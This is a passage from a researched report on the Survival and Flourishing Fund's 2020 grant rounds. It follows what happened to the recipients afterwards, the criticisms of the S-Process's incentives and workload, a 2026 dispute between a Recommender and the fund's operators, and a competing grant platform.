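SFF marked both of Topos's grants "conditional support", while every other 2020 entry was for general support. SFF did not publish the condition or report whether Topos had met it.

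SFF also said the H2 list contained "most" of the endorsed recommendations and that it might add others later. The current list has the same 29 H2 grants, in the same amounts, as the announcement, so SFF does not seem to have added any. Grants that a Recommender vetoed would be missing from both.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* puts his grants for the year at $4.3 million, "mostly via SFF's grant rounds". That is $675,000 more than SFF's lists show for him. The difference could include gifts made outside SFF, vetoed grants or payments that fell in a different year. The figures suggest that the lists cover most of his giving in 2020.

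An organisation's absence from the 2020 lists is weak evidence that the Recommenders turned it down. The Longevity Research Institute had the largest combined recommendation in the fourth quarter of 2019 but was on neither list. A reader asked Tallinn whether he had lost interest in ageing research. He replied that he was still happy to support it, though he considered it less important than reducing existential risk, and that he believed the institute hadn't applied to the more recent rounds.

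Two details of the H2 list have changed since the announcement. The source of the $218,000 for Oxford's Research Scholars Programme is now "SAF" instead of SFF, and the receiving charity for the Center for Applied Utilitarianism is now "N/A" instead of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both changes appear in *sff grants*, which ends with the second half of 2021, so SFF probably made them before it published its next round in 2022. SFF gives no reason for either change.

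On its H2 application form, SFF used "SAF" for its sister project, which EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* calls Survival and Flourishing Projects. That project was for smaller grants, so the $218,000 to the University of Oxford does not fit it well. SFF says it occasionally uses donor-advised funds other than its own, but does not say whether it did so for this grant. Excluding the Oxford money from SFF's H2 total lowers that total from $650,000 to $432,000 but does not change the total for the round.

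The meaning of "N/A" is also unclear. SFF used it for Effective Thesis in the original announcement, so the label alone does not show that a grant fell through.

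## How the grants and the process have been judged since

Most of the published judgements since 2020 are about the procedure and come from people who took part in it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the amounts and purposes of its grants but not what the recipients did with the money. The closest evidence of how the grants have been judged is whether later Recommenders supported the same organisations again. Renewed support shows that a Recommender expected further funding to do some good, but the Recommender may have known little about what the earlier grants achieved.

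Results would be hard to measure in any case. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and first served as a Recommender in 2021, argued in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that many of the best grants in this field have very long-tailed payoffs, with a few successes accounting for most of the value. He worried that checking an organisation's record every time it needs money discourages it from taking risks. One proposed remedy is to pay for big successes afterwards, but he saw little enthusiasm for doing this on the scale required.

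Habryka, a Recommender in H2 2020, later listed past grants he considered particularly good, including SFF's $524,000 for the Fund for Alignment Research in 2022. He intended the list to show applicants to another programme the kind of grant it was meant to make, so the list is not a review of outcomes either.

### The recipients after 2020

The table shows the amounts for five of the 2020 recipients in SFF's later lists. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and include matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025 and which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

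| Recipient | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LessWrong, later Lightcone Infrastructure | 430 | 1,935 | 1,000 | 2,143 | 2,434 | 1,311 | 3,682 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 883 | – | – | – | 54 | 1,607 | – |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 254 | 1,207 | 450 | – | – | – | 5 |
| Future of Humanity Institute programmes | 248 | 765 | – | – | – | – | – |
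| Leverage Research | 80 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The LessWrong team has had the steadiest support. SFF recommended $1,055,000 for it in the first half of 2021, and the team has appeared on SFF's lists every year since. It also stopped depending on CFAR as its host, and by 2025 Lightcone was itself the receiving charity for several smaller projects.

Another large funder, Open Philanthropy, partly agreed. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) lists $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, plus a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Much of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also provided $3,011,000 of Lightcone's 2026 total, so the two endorsements are not fully independent.

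CFAR's support, by contrast, shrank. It received the largest recommendation of the first 2021 round, $1,207,000, and then $450,000 in late 2022. It received nothing for its own work over the next three years, then $5,000 in 2026. SFF gave no reason for the decline. Recommenders may have lost confidence in CFAR, but it may also have asked for little or not applied.

MIRI's record shows that a small grant doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of the recipient. MIRI received the largest total in 2020, then nothing for its own work until $54,000 in 2024. In the 2024 round, Mowshowitz was confident that MIRI deserved support, but its needs exceeded his whole budget and he thought it could raise money elsewhere. He therefore gave priority to groups that other donors would find harder to assess.

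In 2025 MIRI received a matching pledge of $1,607,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, among that year's Recommenders. If SFF still applied its conflict rule from late 2021, neither could have directed money to MIRI, and the pledge was based on the other Recommenders' judgements.

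The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, the year SFF recommended $248,000 for its Research Scholars Programme. SFF's 2021 recommendations for the institute's work went through BERI instead of the university. They included $270,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford that year and still receives SFF money as an independent organisation.

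SFF has listed no further grants to Leverage Research itself, but in 2026 it recommended $46,000 for *The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0*, a history of the organisation's earlier years.

### What the process rewarded

After his first round in 2021, Mowshowitz warned that the S-Process encouraged applicants to ask for large sums and favoured those who could tell a legible story, with links to credible people and no obvious risks.

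The incentive to ask for more came partly from the form of the marginal value functions, for which Recommenders then entered a limit beyond which money had no value. In the straight-line case, with first-dollar value v₀ and limit L, a Recommender whose money is worth λ elsewhere will fund an organisation up to

x = L × (1 − λ/v₀).

The grant is therefore proportional to L. Suppose v₀ is 10 and λ is 5. An organisation with a limit of $100,000 gets $50,000. If it asks for $500,000 and the Recommender accepts that figure as the limit, it gets $250,000, even though its first dollar is worth no more than before.

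By 2024 Mowshowitz was seeing many applications that fitted his own description, some from groups asking for far more than they had ever spent. He went through them again to correct for inflated requests and tried to reward modest ones. The software had also improved, letting Recommenders build a curve from several straight segments, so they could give an organisation's first $100,000 a very high priority and anything beyond it almost none. He guessed that asking for more still paid off on average, though less than before, but noted that it had backfired with at least one Recommender.

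He had no remedy for the advantage that applicants gained from being known. With well over 100 applications to assess, he was most confident in a project when someone he trusted was working on it or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive result himself. He tried to correct for this but doubted that he had done enough. Outsiders with good projects could miss out on funding because the Recommender lacked the time to assess them.

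### The 2026 complaint and SFF's reply

In mid-2026 a Recommender from that year's round, whom commenters call Zach, published a much harsher assessment, *SFF is very suboptimal*. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company behind SFF's software and operations, replied in the comments.

Zach liked the basic idea of the S-Process but thought SFF carried it out badly. The post still describes the funding decisions as "moderately good", probably worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. This was a guess based largely on earlier rounds, since the Funders had not yet settled the 2026 grants.

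The most concrete criticism was about workload. SFF had told Recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but Zach found that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. Ashkie answered that Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. There had been about 120 proposals the year before, and the required work was otherwise the same.

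That clarifies the task but doesn't show that it fits into 30 hours. The 2024 round had three or four three-hour meetings. If the 2026 meetings were similar and counted towards the 30 hours, they left about 22 to 25 minutes for each of the 50 proposals, or less if any time went to skimming the rest. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reported always exceeding the 30 hours, sometimes several times over, despite already knowing many of the applicants.

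Zach complained about the division of labour, saying that every Recommender evaluated every application except those they had no interest in. Ashkie replied that the Recommenders did divide the proposals, by marking their interest in the app and claiming some for closer investigation. So they had a way to divide the proposals, and the remaining disagreement is about how well it worked.

A more serious problem for the grants is that some Recommenders' curves did not express their views. One experienced Recommender first entered curves that gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and changed some of them after Zach objected. A commenter who may have been that person thought the original figures made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post. Zach suspected that subtler errors remained, especially for matching pledges, where several Recommenders may have kept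 the default settings. Ashkie's reply did not address the curves.

He also did not respond to the complaint that Recommenders paid too little attention to how long an applicant's existing money would last, or to whether another donor would cover the gap. Zach blamed a lack of training for Recommenders and software that did not make these facts prominent. The post lists a lack of continuity as a separate problem, because nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next and most Recommenders have never done the job before.

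Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision, and SFF ran the round only once a year. Ashkie pointed to "speculation grants", which selected people can approve quickly before the main round. These people had approved more than $8 million in April and May. Zach objected that applicants had to make a separate case for urgent money to be considered at all. Ashkie said this was part of the same form and the question about urgency was optional.

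Zach also thought the form was exceptionally long. Ashkie feared that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention. One commenter, used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, found SFF's form much easier, though repetitive.

Some of the smaller charges were wrong or overstated. People, not AI, chose the confusing short names for applications, and SFC did interview users, though Ashkie agreed that more interviews would help. Zach's report of lost notes was partly right. According to the edit log, one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text. Ashkie acknowledged that SFC's software was not consistently excellent or free of bugs.

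Mowshowitz considered Zach's specific criticisms valid but kept a positive view of SFF overall. He said the process was "clearly breaking down" under more than 200 applications, but that the AI tools had improved and there were far more good projects to fund than in 2021.

### What could apply to 2020

The complaint about curves probably applies best to the 2020 rounds. The simpler curves used then gave Recommenders less control than the 2026 software does, and a large request could have led them to enter a higher limit. Without the Recommenders' numbers, nobody outside SFF can check how often this happened. Being known could also have helped applicants, given how many recipients had ties to SFF's founder or Recommenders.

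Continuity was less of a problem in at least one respect, because at least two of the H2 Recommenders had also served in late 2019. The process was faster too, with about three months between the H2 deadline and the planned payments. An organisation that missed one of that year's two rounds could try again within months.

Most of the other complaints concern things that came later. The 2020 rounds ran on a spreadsheet, without AI summaries, matching pledges or a speculation-grant filter. SFF has not published how many applications it received or how many hours Recommenders worked in 2020. But it recommended money for only 14 recipients in H1 and 21 in H2, compared with more than 110 entries on the 2026 list.

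### A much larger fund, and a competitor

The sums have also grown. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals that add up to $19.4 million for 2021 and about $42 million for 2023, including $9.6 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The same page lists $3.625 million for H2 2020, which is $20,000 more than the sum of the listed grants. In 2025 SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

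The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects its 2026 main round to total $63.64 million. That is nearly twelve times the total for both 2020 rounds and more than double the top of its own estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second Funder and accounts for about $29 million of the listed recommendations. Tallinn accounts for about $25 million outright and another $9 million in matching pledges, so some of the expected total depends on what recipients raise elsewhere.

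Both donors also made tentative commitments to a competing platform. Habryka, who had helped build SFF's software, announced it in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million. The platform keeps the core of the S-Process, including value rankings for projects and evaluators, but changes much of what Zach had criticised. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise and skip meetings, and they receive 2% of the money they direct. Habryka planned a round every three months, with a short application form and no speculation-grant filter.

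SFF's filter was less strict than Habryka first wrote. He softened the wording after a commenter pointed out that Recommenders could admit applications without a speculation grant. Judges and applicants still overlap on the new platform, whose first evaluators included Habryka as well as Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.
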